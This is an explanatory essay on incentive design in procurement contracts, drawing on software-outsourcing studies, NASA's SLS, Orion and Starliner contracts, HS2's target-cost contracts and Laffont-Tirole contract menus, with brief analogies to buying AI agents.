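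The results followed this pattern. In the paper's estimates, an extra point of flexibility went with about 0.21 more points of quality under time and materials and almost no change under a fixed price. It also went with about 160,000 more profit under a fixed price and 41,000 more under time and materials, though Gopal and Koka could not distinguish the time-and-materials figure from zero.

The same coefficients show that the quality advantage of a fixed price was smaller in more flexible relationships. On projects one point below average in flexibility, fixed-price software scored about 0.53 points higher than hourly software, but the gap almost disappeared on projects one point above average. The fixed price seems to have mattered most when the parties kept to the letter of the contract, and to have made little difference to quality when the supplier was cooperative.

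Gopal and Koka suggest that a fixed-price client offers flexibility partly to stop a supplier under pressure from cutting quality, and they ask whether quality falls when the client is inflexible. In their data, quality hardly changed with the client's flexibility. However, the same manager rated both flexibility and quality, so a manager who remembered a project fondly could have rated both too high. The profit figures came from the firm's accounts, so they do not have this problem.

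### When the job is likely to change

All of this concerns projects that someone thought could be done under the contract they had. Bajari and Tadelis's 2001 model deals with the earlier choice of which contract to use. They argue that neither party has much private information at the start and that both are uncertain about later design changes, according to *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013). The buyer therefore has to weigh the savings that a fixed price encourages against the cost of renegotiating the price at every change, which hourly payment largely avoids.

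A simplified example with invented numbers shows why complexity matters. Suppose a fixed price leads the supplier to find £10,000 of savings, which the bidding passes on to the buyer, and a major change costs £25,000 in haggling and delay. A fixed price is then worthwhile if the chance of such a change is below 40 per cent. On a simple job, the buyer might spend £2,000 on a thorough specification and reduce that chance to 10 per cent, which leaves her £5,500 better off than under hourly billing. On a complex job, an equally thorough specification might cost £15,000, which is more than the savings. If she leaves the specification loose and the chance of a change is 60 per cent, the expected cost of haggling and delay is £15,000, so hourly billing is the better choice for the complex job with either specification.

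The model also explains why the two extremes are popular. With a fixed price, the buyer doesn't need to measure the supplier's costs. Time and materials reduces the need to verify quality, because the supplier gains nothing by skimping. A contract in between, such as one with β at one half, requires the buyer to do some of both.

Dey, Fan and Zhang give similar advice in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* (2010), but focus more on what the buyer can check. They recommend fixed prices for simple software with a short development time. Hourly contracts can work for more complex software if the buyer has a good way to audit the work. They count among the risks of a fixed price both the renegotiation that concerns Bajari and Tadelis and the chance that the vendor will cut quality to save money.

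The evidence on project size fits these models only loosely. Fink and Lichtenstein studied the contracts of a leading European bank and found that more expensive projects were more likely to be billed hourly. Larger projects had less detailed specifications relative to their size, which explained the whole effect of price. Where the specification was detailed, a high price made much less difference. In Gopal and Koka's sample, however, fixed-price projects were larger. This may be because the supplier prefers a fixed price on large jobs, as the 2008 paper found, and the type of contract could depend on who had more say in the negotiation.

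"Fixed price" can also mean several things. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss examined 270 software contracts signed by a large international bank, and about a third were neither plain fixed-price nor plain hourly contracts. Some were hourly contracts with a cap on the total bill. Others fixed the price and forbade any change to the specification, which the bank tended to do when it was sure of what it wanted and did not know the supplier well. The standard fixed-price contract allowed changes to the specification, on the understanding that the supplier would charge its costs plus a reasonable margin for them. β is then zero for the original job and above 1 for every change. A supplier can therefore bid low for the original job and make its money on the changes, much as Decarolis suspected Italian builders of doing.

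### Evidence beyond the one firm

The Indian results come from a favourable setting, because the fixed-price clients in Gopal and Koka's sample had already bought an average of ten projects from the firm, and a supplier that cheats a repeat customer risks losing a lot of future work. The regressions control for the number of earlier projects, but they can't show how the firm would have treated a client it never expected to see again. Other suppliers may also have less reputation to protect. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), as summarised by Fink and Lichtenstein, studied 230 projects and found that firms with weaker reputations were more likely to get fixed-price contracts.

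The data are also old. The catalogue entry for a 2009 reprint of the paper by Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues dates the first set of projects to 1995–1998, and the second set cannot be later than the working paper. Software firms now often release programs in small pieces and test them automatically, which in the review example would raise q and strengthen the case for a fixed price. But clients who see working software every fortnight also tend to change their minds more often.

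Ethiraj and colleagues (2005), also listed in Fink and Lichtenstein's table, examined 138 projects and again found higher profits under time and materials. The evidence on quality is thinner. Srivastava and Teo (2012), in *Contract Performance in Offshore Systems Development*, studied 160 offshore projects by Indian suppliers. More specific contracts improved cost and quality more when they were combined with mechanistic governance, their term for formal procedures for controlling the work. This fits the view that a detailed specification needs someone to check it, but it doesn't show which form of payment produces better software.

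By contrast, an article in AZ Big Media, based on advice from the software company Belitsoft, cites a peer-reviewed study that linked fixed prices to a higher risk of project failure than time and materials. The article's explanation matches Bajari and Tadelis's model, in which hourly contracts allow necessary changes without costly renegotiation. The account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells software development, so it deserves little weight. It also need not contradict Gopal and Koka, who sampled completed projects, because fixed prices could improve the software that gets finished while causing more projects to fail.

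Two industry studies in engineering, from 1986 and 2010, found no clear relationship between contract type and project performance, according to *How do contract types and incentives matter to project performance*. If fixed prices help where faults surface early and hurt where they stay hidden, the average effect across many kinds of project could easily be near zero.

Direct evidence of quality shading in software is harder to find than complaints about quality. *Backsourcing of Software Development* (2021) reviewed cases in which companies brought outsourced work back in-house and found that quality problems were the most common reason, cited in 12 cases, three of them in software development. The review does not link these problems to the form of payment, and poor work can also result from an incompetent supplier or a client who explained the job badly.

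*A Critical Evaluation of Failure in a Nearshore Outsourcing Project* (2021) describes one such failure in more detail: a New Zealand government contract with the supplier Talent2. An industry insider quoted there says that bidders for very complex projects roughly estimate the cost, add something for what they have missed and hope for the best. The ministry later proposed to withhold payment because of outstanding defects, which it could do because it knew about them. To document shading, researchers would have to look for faults the buyer had missed, as Olken's engineers did when they dug up the Indonesian roads. Ratings by a supplier's own managers are a poor substitute.

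## Cost-plus and fixed-price spacecraft at NASA

NASA has bought crewed spacecraft under both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts, and auditors have followed the results for years. Boeing builds the main stage of the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket for Moon missions, and Lockheed Martin builds Orion, the capsule on top of it, both on cost-plus terms. For flights to the International Space Station, NASA agreed fixed prices with Boeing and SpaceX, which each developed a capsule. Boeing's work under both types of contract makes it a little easier to separate the effect of the contract from that of the supplier. The costs aren't comparable, since a Moon rocket is harder to build than a capsule for low orbit.

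### Award fees on the Moon programme

On SLS and Orion, NASA has relied heavily on award fees, so β is 1 and F depends on how officials rate matters such as technical progress, schedule and cost control. Federal purchasing rules have allowed 91 to 100 per cent of the fee pool for "excellent" work and 76 to 90 per cent for "very good" work. Both ratings are meant for contractors that have met their overall cost, schedule and technical requirements.

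NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined Boeing's contract in *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018). The first main stage was two and a half years late, and the auditors expected the work to cost at least $8.9 billion by 2021, about twice the amount originally planned. NASA had nonetheless rated Boeing "excellent" in three review periods and "very good" in three others, and had paid it $323 million, or 90 per cent of the available fees. The auditors questioned nearly $64 million of that.

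Even a stricter rating would have given Boeing little reason to control its costs. The pool was about $359 million, so lowering the rating from 90 to 75 per cent would have cost the company about $54 million, while NASA was reimbursing it for billions of dollars in extra spending.

The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported in *Human Space Exploration* (2019) that NASA had paid more than $200 million in award fees on the SLS stages and Orion contracts between 2014 and 2018, while both programmes fell further behind schedule. In a 2020 audit of Orion, the Inspector General judged that NASA had overpaid Lockheed Martin by at least $27.8 million, and objected to a clause that let the company recover, at the end of the contract, fees it had failed to earn earlier.

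Award fees are meant to reward qualities that no test measures, but here officials could measure the lateness and overspending and still paid most of the fee. They may have seen good engineering that a schedule doesn't show. But the people who rate a contractor often help run the programme, so a poor rating would reflect badly on them too.

The largest proportional overrun in these audits was on NASA's second mobile launcher, a steel tower for assembling and launching a larger version of SLS. In June 2019 NASA hired Bechtel to deliver it by March 2023 under a cost-plus-award-fee contract worth $383 million. According to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*, the contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion when NASA ordered work to stop in February 2026. The Inspector General had concluded in 2022 that Bechtel's poor performance accounted for more than 70 per cent of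 the cost increase up to then, and that the firm had underestimated how complex the job was. A supplier that underestimates a cost-plus job still gets its costs back, so it has little incentive to estimate accurately.

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer should in theory get sound work, since the supplier saves nothing by skimping. SLS did fly well on its first mission in November 2022, four years after the date NASA had committed to. Orion returned safely from that flight, but its heat shield lost material in more than 100 places.

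Boeing's later work on SLS suggests that removing the reason to skimp is not enough to ensure good work. NASA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Reports*, a catalogue of recent audits, summarises a 2024 review of the larger rocket that found ineffective quality management and an inexperienced workforce at Boeing. The auditors recommended financial penalties for breaches of quality standards, but NASA refused. Boeing gained nothing from bad work but also lost very little by it. This was not moral hazard in the usual sense, because the inspectors had seen the defects.

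### Fixed prices for flights to the Station

NASA traditionally owned and controlled the vehicles it paid for, but under the Commercial Crew Program the supplier owns the spacecraft and NASA buys flights. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for its Starliner capsule and with SpaceX for Crew Dragon. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) gives the prices, and its *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (June 2026) gives the results.

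| | Boeing (Starliner) | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Part for development and test flights | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat | $90 million | $55 million |
| Certified to carry astronauts | 2027 at the earliest | 2020 |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | One test flight | 12 |

Each contract covered development, test flights and six round trips to the Station. NASA paid when the supplier reached milestones, such as a readiness review, a launch or a completed mission, and could pay up to 75 per cent of a mission's price before launch. To limit its financial risk, the agency agreed not to pay for later missions until the supplier had passed a design review for flights to the Station. It waived this rule for a third mission in 2018.

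The acceptance test was certification. Before regular flights could start, each firm had to show that its vehicle met detailed safety requirements that NASA had published in 2011. The firms produced the evidence through their own tests and analysis, and NASA reviewed it. The reliability of certification therefore depended on the quality of the firms' tests and on NASA's ability to spot what was missing.

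The prices were also not entirely fixed. In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more for its third to sixth missions, partly to avoid an expected gap in flights and partly to keep Boeing in the programme. NASA OIG considered $187 million of this unnecessary and pointed out that NASA had not asked SpaceX for an alternative, although SpaceX had quoted shorter lead times. Boeing replied that shorter preparation times and flexible launch dates were well worth the money. According to SpaceNews, it also denied that its commitment had wavered.

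Whoever is right about the value, the episode shows how a fixed price can become negotiable. NASA wanted two different spacecraft so that a fault in one would not leave it without transport. It had only two suppliers, so it would lose its backup if Boeing left. A buyer in that position can hold a supplier to the agreed price only if the supplier would rather accept it than leave.

### What the Starliner investigation found

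Starliner had problems well before anyone flew in it. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error in the software caused it to fire its thrusters excessively and enter the wrong orbit, and ten thrusters failed. During preparations for a second flight in August 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. When that flight took place in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams then flew to the Station on the crewed test in June 2024. As the capsule approached, five thrusters stopped working and it temporarily could not fully control its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the propulsion system also leaked. NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. NASA had planned for the mission to last 8 to 14 days.

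NASA appointed an independent team to investigate and published the team's report on 19 February 2026. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It described a combination of hardware failures, "qualification gaps", leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. The technical cause of the thruster failures was still under investigation.

Boeing's testing had not adequately covered the conditions that Starliner's propulsion system would meet in use, and the system had operated outside the limits within which it was qualified, or shown to work. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate systems engineering and its reliance on subcontractors it did not supervise sufficiently. They recommended more realistic tests and more frequent sensor readings to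 make faults easier to detect and diagnose.

Their most striking finding was that the design did not meet a requirement that the propulsion system still be able to perform the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit after any two failures. The design had lacked this protection since early development, and nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch. As with the wall ties in Edinburgh, the product passed years of checks even though it lacked something the specification required. But a bricklayer can see how deep he has set a tie, while Boeing's engineers may not have known about the flaw. If they didn't know, they were not quietly lowering quality to save money, though the company may have spent too little on looking for faults.

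The failures on the earlier uncrewed flights should have been investigated more thoroughly. In a letter to staff, quoted at length by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that investigators often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained, and that they sometimes got even the immediate cause wrong. Isaacman placed much of the responsibility on NASA, which had managed the contract, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew.

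### What NASA could see, and what it chose not to see

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman blamed a "limited-touch acquisition and management posture" for leaving NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft. The investigators traced this to the start of the programme. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes their statement that the governing agreements barred NASA's teams from giving feedback during key design phases or insisting that the supplier resolve their comments.

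NASA funded early development under Space Act Agreements from 2010, before it signed the fixed-price contracts. It could have combined a fixed price with the right to comment on drawings, but it gave the supplier more freedom because it hoped for cheaper and faster development, and because it was buying a service.

The effect on incentives is the same as in the school-building example, where v was the quality the buyer could check and h the quality she couldn't. If NASA can examine a thruster's full test record, a missing test is part of v, and NASA can withhold a milestone payment until the supplier runs it. If NASA sees only a summary, the same test is part of h, and a fixed-price supplier who runs it pays for it and earns nothing extra. So the less NASA can see, the more of the work a fixed-price supplier can profit from skimping on. Cost-plus suppliers can also hide mistakes more easily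 when NASA sees less, but they don't keep the money they save.

The Inspector General also found in a 2026 audit that NASA did not exercise its limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data before the crewed flight, so it never fully analysed failures that had occurred in simulation. The Inspector General attributed NASA's complacency to Boeing's long experience in space and its use of components that had flown before. NASA also accepted launch schedules that Boeing had no realistic chance of meeting.

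Buyers of AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. A provider may supply a log of every step the agent took, but the log is of little use to a buyer who checks only whether the tests passed.

NASA's own incentives made matters worse. Witnesses told the investigators that managers in the Commercial Crew Program believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA acknowledged that its wish for two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Some of the people checking the spacecraft badly needed it to pass, much like the officials who gave out award fees on SLS, whereas the formulas in contract theory assume a buyer who wants to find the defects.

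### Did Boeing's losses lead it to cut corners?

By the end of 2024, Boeing had lost about $2 billion on Starliner, nearly half the original contract price. It recorded a charge of $410 million after the failed flight in 2019, mainly to pay for another uncrewed test, and a further $523 million in its annual report for 2024. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA would have reimbursed most of these losses and might have added a fee.

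The most serious design flaw dated from early development, years before Boeing's first large charge, so its timing does not suggest that Boeing's losses led it to save on safety. NASA, in its summary of the investigation, and NASA OIG, in its summary of its audit, blame weak testing, unrealistic schedules, overconfidence and poor leadership. The defects are not attributed in either summary to savings prompted by the losses.

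Simple theory doesn't predict such a link either, because a fixed-price supplier saves a dollar by skipping a dollar's worth of testing, whether it is making a profit or a loss. Boeing therefore had this incentive from the day it signed, when it presumably expected a profit.

Losses could make leaving more attractive to a supplier. Suppose a supplier can still collect $900 million and needs to spend $700 million to finish. It will carry on, however much it has already lost. If the buyer then asks for another $300 million of tests, the supplier would lose a further $100 million by finishing, and it may prefer to stop. A buyer desperate to keep a second supplier might decide to skip some of the tests. This would fit NASA's concern about losing Boeing, but the investigation's published findings do not show that Boeing threatened to leave or that NASA dropped a test to keep it.

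Some of Boeing's behaviour also suggests that it was not simply cutting corners. It paid to repeat the uncrewed flight and, after the valves stuck, replaced the capsule's service module, which holds most of the propulsion system. Boeing could not hide these failures and NASA would not certify the vehicle without a response, so the fixed price made Boeing pay for its own mistakes. Gopal and Koka proposed this mechanism for software. It works less well for a fault that engineers can patch without understanding, because a deeper investigation costs the supplier money and may find nothing.

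The reports therefore support the conclusion that Boeing tested too little, that NASA saw too little of its work, and that a fixed price gave Boeing no extra revenue for more testing. They don't establish whether anyone at Boeing skipped a test for financial reasons, which would require the company's internal records.

### Why SpaceX did better

Zimmerman, a space historian, objects to the official emphasis on oversight. SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and produced a capsule that works, so he thinks NASA should stop buying from Boeing and leave good companies alone. He is right that the form of contract cannot explain why one supplier succeeded and the other failed. But he also claims that SpaceX was on time, which is false. According to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, both firms had agreed to have vehicles ready by 2017 and both ran into serious trouble.

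SpaceX had similar difficulties. It had planned to land Crew Dragon on its engines, with light parachutes as a backup, but then switched to relying on the parachutes and had to strengthen them. In an April 2019 test, three parachutes failed and SpaceX lost the test vehicle. SpaceX changed the design, ran more tests and received its certification the following year.

Several differences between the companies could account for the result. SpaceX had already flown 17 cargo missions to the Station with an earlier version of its capsule, while Starliner was new. SpaceX could also expect to sell seats to private customers, so it stood to gain more from a reliable vehicle than NASA's payments. This is close to Hart's argument that a builder who keeps an interest in the finished building has reason to build it well. Boeing owned its vehicle on the same terms, but ownership encourages quality only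 if the owner expects to use the vehicle enough.

NASA may also have supervised the two firms differently. In 2020 Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said that NASA had probably spent more time examining SpaceX's newer methods than Boeing's traditional ones. If so, the firms did not work under identical arrangements, which weakens the comparison between them, and SpaceX may have benefited from NASA's doubts about it.

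NASA has more recently used fixed prices for lunar landers, again buying a service from companies that own their vehicles, SpaceX and Blue Origin. A March 2026 audit found that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. These figures measure what NASA has agreed to pay, so they could stay low even if the companies were losing heavily, as Boeing did. The auditors were less satisfied with safety. They found that the planned uncrewed tests would not fully match the real missions and that NASA was not ensuring that SpaceX's lander would meet a requirement for manual control, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*.

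NASA's safety advisers have similar doubts about fixed-price development of crewed vehicles. In their 2025 report, they repeat a concern that the move to commercial contracts has exposed weaknesses in safety assurance and risk management, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

The Inspector General's remedy for Starliner was to enforce the fixed-price contract more strictly. The auditors questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing related to flights that may never take place, and recommended that NASA withhold further payments until it certifies the capsule. They also asked for access to suppliers' simulation tests when hardware or software changes, and for clearer rules on declaring a mishap, since NASA had taken 21 months to classify the 2024 flight correctly. NASA accepted all six recommendations listed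 in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026), none of which calls for a return to cost-plus.

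## Target costs and shared overruns on Britain's High Speed 2 railway

NASA's contracts left overruns almost entirely with one side, whereas a target-cost contract divides them between buyer and contractor. Britain initially used target-cost contracts for the tunnels, viaducts and embankments of High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, but removed much of the contractors' share of overruns before full construction began.

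### How pain-gain sharing works

Suppose the parties agree a target cost of 100 and a fee of 8, in millions of pounds, and share any difference from the target equally. The contract also caps the supplier's loss at its fee, so in the worst case it gets its costs back and earns nothing. If C is the final cost, the supplier's profit is

8 − 0.5(C − 100), but never less than zero.

The cap binds when half the overrun equals the fee, which happens at a cost of 116.

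| Final cost | Buyer pays | Supplier's profit | Supplier's loss from spending £1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98 | 18 | 50p |
| 100 | 108 | 8 | 50p |
| 116 | 116 | 0 | nothing |
| 130 | 130 | 0 | nothing |

Above £116 million, the buyer pays all further costs, so the agreement works like a cost-plus contract. A supplier heading for £130 million would gain nothing by saving £10 million, because £120 million is still above the cap.

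The cap can weaken the incentive long before the cost reaches it. The final cost is unknown during the work, so the supplier has to weight its half share by the chance of finishing below 116. If that chance is 50%, wasting a pound costs the supplier 25p on average. If the parties set the target far too low, the supplier may expect from the start to exceed the cap, and the sharing rule then has almost no effect.

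Buyers accept caps because construction firms work on thin margins. A firm that had to pay half of an unlimited overrun might go bankrupt, ask for a very large fee or decline to bid.

### The contracts for High Speed 2

HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company in charge of the railway, divided the main civil engineering into seven contracts with a total target price of £6.1 billion in 2016 prices. Four joint ventures of construction firms won them. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two* (2020) reported that the contractors were originally liable for 60 per cent of any forecast increase above the target, so β was 0.4. A government answer on Parallel Parliament's *High Speed 2 Line* page describes them as two-stage design-and-build contracts based on NEC3 Option C, a standard British target-cost form. In a two-stage contract, the firm develops the design and price before it builds.

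During the first stage, the expected cost of the main civil works rose from £5.8 billion in April 2017 to £10.7 billion in October 2019, according to Building's *HS2 and DfT ‘underestimated complexity and risk’ of project*. Sixty per cent of that increase would be about £2.9 billion, nearly half the original target for all seven contracts.

HS2 Ltd responded by replacing the fixed target with an estimated cost worked out jointly with the contractors, and it agreed to fund any increase above that estimate. The contractors would earn a fee set as a percentage of the contract cost. They would lose part of it if they missed performance targets, including those for cost and schedule, but could "claw back" lost fees by improving later. Limits on the adjustments prevented any contractor from losing all of the fee it had at risk. Contractors would also receive a share of any contingency money left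 at the end.

HS2 Ltd expected these terms to save £1 billion, because contractors who carried less risk would charge less. The National Audit Office thought the change was a reasonable response to the causes of the cost increases, but warned that HS2 Ltd would have to manage the risks it had taken on.

The incentives in the new terms all weakened as costs rose. A contractor that had lost as much fee as the limits allowed had nothing more to lose, and a share of the remaining contingency is worth nothing once the contingency has run out. The claw-back gives a contractor that has fallen behind a reason to recover, but it also reduces the financial penalty for falling behind. It resembles the clause in Lockheed Martin's Orion contract that NASA's Inspector General criticised. If the percentage fee applied to the agreed estimate, spending more would not raise it, but if it applied to actual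 spending, it would push β above 1.

HS2 Ltd has not published the fee percentage, the proportion at risk or the contractors' share of the contingency, so outsiders can't work out how much a contractor lost by overspending. *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025), James Stewart's inquiry for the transport secretary, has a chapter on the civil engineering contracts, but the published version omits it for commercial confidentiality.

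### Building before the design was ready

The government told HS2 Ltd to start construction in April 2020. Mark Wild, the company's chief executive since December 2024, thinks this was too early. He told MPs, in evidence published as the Transport Committee's *Delivering major infrastructure* (2025), that the contractors held "virtually none" of the risk because they could not price it. HS2 Ltd had begun without enough finished design and still needed more than 7,000 local consents. In July 2025, the design was only 84 per cent complete. The civil engineering was about 60 per cent complete, although the original plan had it largely finished by then.

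Wild said the contractors' inability to price the risk should have been a warning. If firms that build tunnels can't estimate what a tunnel will cost, the buyer's estimate is probably unreliable too. Alan Over, a senior official at the Department for Transport, gave the same committee an example of how the government missed this warning. Officials had set the project's target at the P50 level, a cost they thought it had an even chance of staying within, and added contingency on top. They argued over whether 48 or 50 per cent was the right level of confidence, when the core estimate of £35 billion was badly wrong.

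Stewart found that ministers and HS2 Ltd repeatedly put the schedule ahead of cost, including when they awarded the construction stage of the civil engineering contracts. He called these contracts by far the largest source of cost increases and a "collective failure" of HS2 Ltd, its suppliers and the bodies that approved them. According to a later government review, *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), the scheme's "original sins" included awarding the contracts with immature designs and on terms that did not manage risk.

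According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), the incentives to control costs and improve productivity "had not worked as intended". One reason was that HS2 Ltd did not know what it was paying for. In March 2025 it had yet to verify nearly £5 billion of spending on civils and station contracts, and the average backlog was 21 months. A delay that long probably gives contractors little reason to report their costs carefully. HS2 Ltd and the contractors have since identified about £500 million that either fell outside the contracts or lacked records.

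A stronger incentive would still have left much of the overrun in place. The £93.2 billion that HS2 Ltd now hopes to spend on the whole programme is £48.6 billion more than the 2020 budget. The company attributes 34 per cent of the increase to inflation, 32 per cent to underestimation, 23 per cent to inefficient delivery and 11 per cent to work missing from the original scope. The National Audit Office did not audit these figures, but if they are about right, inefficiency accounts for some £11 billion. Wild blames most of the inefficiency on starting too soon, since crews can't work productively while they wait for drawings. If he is right, the contractors could have saved less of that money through their own effort.

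### Renegotiating in 2024 and 2026

In spring 2024 HS2 Ltd tried to renegotiate, mainly by asking the joint ventures to take on more risk. The talks failed. HS2 Ltd had no reliable estimate of the total cost, and the contractors found the offer unattractive.

A supplier on the capped contract with a target of 100 might refuse to give up the cap. If it is heading for a cost of 130, the cap limits its loss to its fee of 8. Without the cap, it would pay half of the 30 overrun and finish with a loss of 7 after its fee. It would gladly accept a new target of 130 with a fresh fee of 8 and half of any savings. The buyer would gain from this new target only if the supplier then brought the cost below 114, because the buyer's half of the savings must first cover the new fee. The supplier would also learn that a large enough overrun can lead to a new target.

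In 2025 HS2 Ltd began a commercial reset that it hoped would save about £2 billion. It first settled what it owed for past work, then offered contractors the chance to earn more by finishing early and efficiently. The National Audit Office warned in June 2026 that the opportunity to save money was "diminishing rapidly" as the work went on. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had asked for updates on the negotiations, and the Department for Transport agreed with the substance of its recommendations but rejected the dates.

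Construction Enquirer's *HS2 renegotiates contracts with construction giants* (2026) reported that two of the four joint ventures, EKFB and Align, signed new contracts in July 2026. Together they are building more than 100 kilometres of the route. HS2 Ltd said the old contracts had placed "almost all risk on the taxpayer", and that the £15 billion set aside for the main civil works in 2020 had run out by 2024. The announcement promised rewards for controlling costs but gave no target or sharing percentage. Sky News' *Key HS2 contracts renegotiated as government scrambles to slash costs* (2026) reported that talks with the other two were thought to be continuing.

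EKFB now looks set to finish the year more than 40 per cent ahead of its earthmoving target, according to BDC Magazine's *HS2 finishes two-mile-long Bucks railway cutting in record year for earthworks* (2026). HS2 Ltd's project director attributed the progress to an unusually dry summer and several years of preparation, so it is too early to credit the new contract.

### Bargaining over the target

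Under a sharing contract, a supplier can increase its profit by spending less or by securing a higher target. If it persuades the buyer to set the target at 110 instead of 100, with the fee still at 8, its profit at a final cost of 100 rises from 8 to 13, although it has saved nothing. The cap also rises from 116 to 126, so the supplier can spend 10 more before it loses its whole fee.

With a 50% share, the supplier gains 50p from every pound added to the target cost, the same as from every pound it really saves, and raising the target may take only a good argument. A larger share increases the reward for both negotiating a higher target and cutting costs. A project that finishes under target may therefore have been managed efficiently or started with a generous target, and the final accounts won't show which.

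Competition keeps the target down when several firms bid on a settled design. In a two-stage contract, however, the parties agree the construction price after the buyer has chosen its contractor, when finding another would delay the project. The parties also bargain during construction, because the target rises under the standard NEC form when the client changes the work. HS2 Ltd had a large backlog of disputed or unsettled changes in 2025.

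None of this proves that HS2's contractors inflated their estimates. The estimates seem to have been too low, since costs later exceeded them by billions. When an MP suggested to Wild that contractors had an interest in an over-specified railway, Wild replied that there was no evidence they had influenced the design.

The same arithmetic would apply to an AI provider that agreed a budget of tokens (the units of text by which providers meter use) with a customer and shared any savings. The provider would gain from doing the job with fewer tokens, but also from persuading the customer that the job needed a larger budget. The work on target-cost contracts deals with firms and doesn't propose such a scheme. The AI agent would respond to the budget only if its instructions or training accounted for it.

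### Letting the supplier choose its share

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, analyses how to set each side's share of an overrun. In their model, the buyer can see the final cost but can't tell whether a low one came from hard work or from a supplier that found the job easy. The supplier knows how difficult the job is, and will exaggerate the difficulty if that brings better terms. Laffont and Tirole propose a menu of contracts designed so that each supplier does best by picking the one meant for it.

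In a simple example, a supplier is equally likely to be efficient, with a job cost of £100 million before any special effort, or less efficient, with a cost of £110 million. Either kind can cut the cost by e million pounds, but the effort is a burden equivalent to e²/40 million pounds. A supplier that bears a share b of its costs keeps cutting until the burden of saving the next pound, e/20, equals b. It therefore saves 20b million pounds, which is £20 million under a fixed price, where b is 1, and £10 million when it bears half.

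A single fixed price has to be 100 if both kinds are to accept it. The less efficient supplier then spends 90, bears a burden of 10 and breaks even. The efficient one spends 80 and is left with a surplus of 10. Now suppose the buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of 95 and a payment of 52.5 plus half the actual cost:

| Supplier's surplus after effort | Efficient | Less efficient |
|---|---|---|
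| Fixed price of 95 | 5 | −5 |
| 52.5 plus half the cost | 5 | 0 |

The less efficient supplier takes the shared contract. The efficient one does equally well under either contract, so a slightly higher fixed price would make it choose the fixed-price one. The buyer pays 95 or 102.5, an average of 98.75, which is 1.25 less than the single fixed price. The less efficient supplier now saves 10 instead of 20, but the efficient supplier's profit is 5 lower.

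If the less efficient supplier bore more of its costs, it would work harder, but the efficient supplier could take the same contract and profit from its £10 million advantage. Its surplus would be 10b, so the buyer has to leave it at least that much under the fixed price. The optimal share for the less efficient supplier balances these two effects. If p is the probability that the supplier is efficient, that share is 1 − p/(2(1 − p)), which is one half when the two types are equally likely and falls to zero, a cost-plus contract, when p reaches two thirds.

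Laffont and Tirole derived the general rule for a continuous range of suppliers. Let θ be the supplier's cost before any effort and ψ(e) the burden of effort. F(θ) is the proportion of suppliers with costs of θ or less, f(θ) is the density of suppliers at θ, and λ is the economic loss from raising each pound in tax. The best level of effort satisfies

ψ′(e) = 1 − (λ/(1 + λ)) × (F(θ)/f(θ)) × ψ″(e).

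The left-hand side is the share of costs the supplier bears. For the most efficient supplier, F is zero, so the share is 1 and the contract is fixed-price. Less efficient suppliers bear a smaller share, because giving them a stronger incentive raises the profit the buyer must leave to every more efficient supplier.

A menu of contracts also discourages suppliers from inflating the target, because a supplier that claims high costs keeps less of its savings. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, began using such a menu in 2004 for the companies that run local electricity networks. Companies that accepted lower spending forecasts kept a larger share of any savings. Ofgem later dropped the menu, partly because it was complicated.

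William Rogerson showed in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation* (2003) that, under some convenient assumptions, a simple choice between one fixed price and cost-plus captures at least three quarters of the benefit of the best possible menu of contracts.

A menu of contracts probably would not have rescued HS2, because a menu reveals what suppliers privately know, and by Wild's account they didn't know the cost either. If they had been offered the choice in 2020, they would presumably have taken cost-plus, which would at least have warned the government before it started building. HS2 was closer to the case Bajari and Tadelis describe, in which both sides are uncertain about the design.

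### Heathrow's Terminal 5

BAA, which then owned Heathrow Airport, deliberately kept the risk when it built Terminal 5. It had studied earlier large projects and concluded that under conventional contracts the terminal would probably be late and well over budget. *Innovation in Megaprojects* (Andrew Davies, David Gann and Tony Douglas, 2009) reports that BAA instead repaid suppliers' costs from open accounts, guaranteed them a profit margin and put their staff into joint teams with its own. If a team beat its targets, the suppliers shared in an incentive fund.

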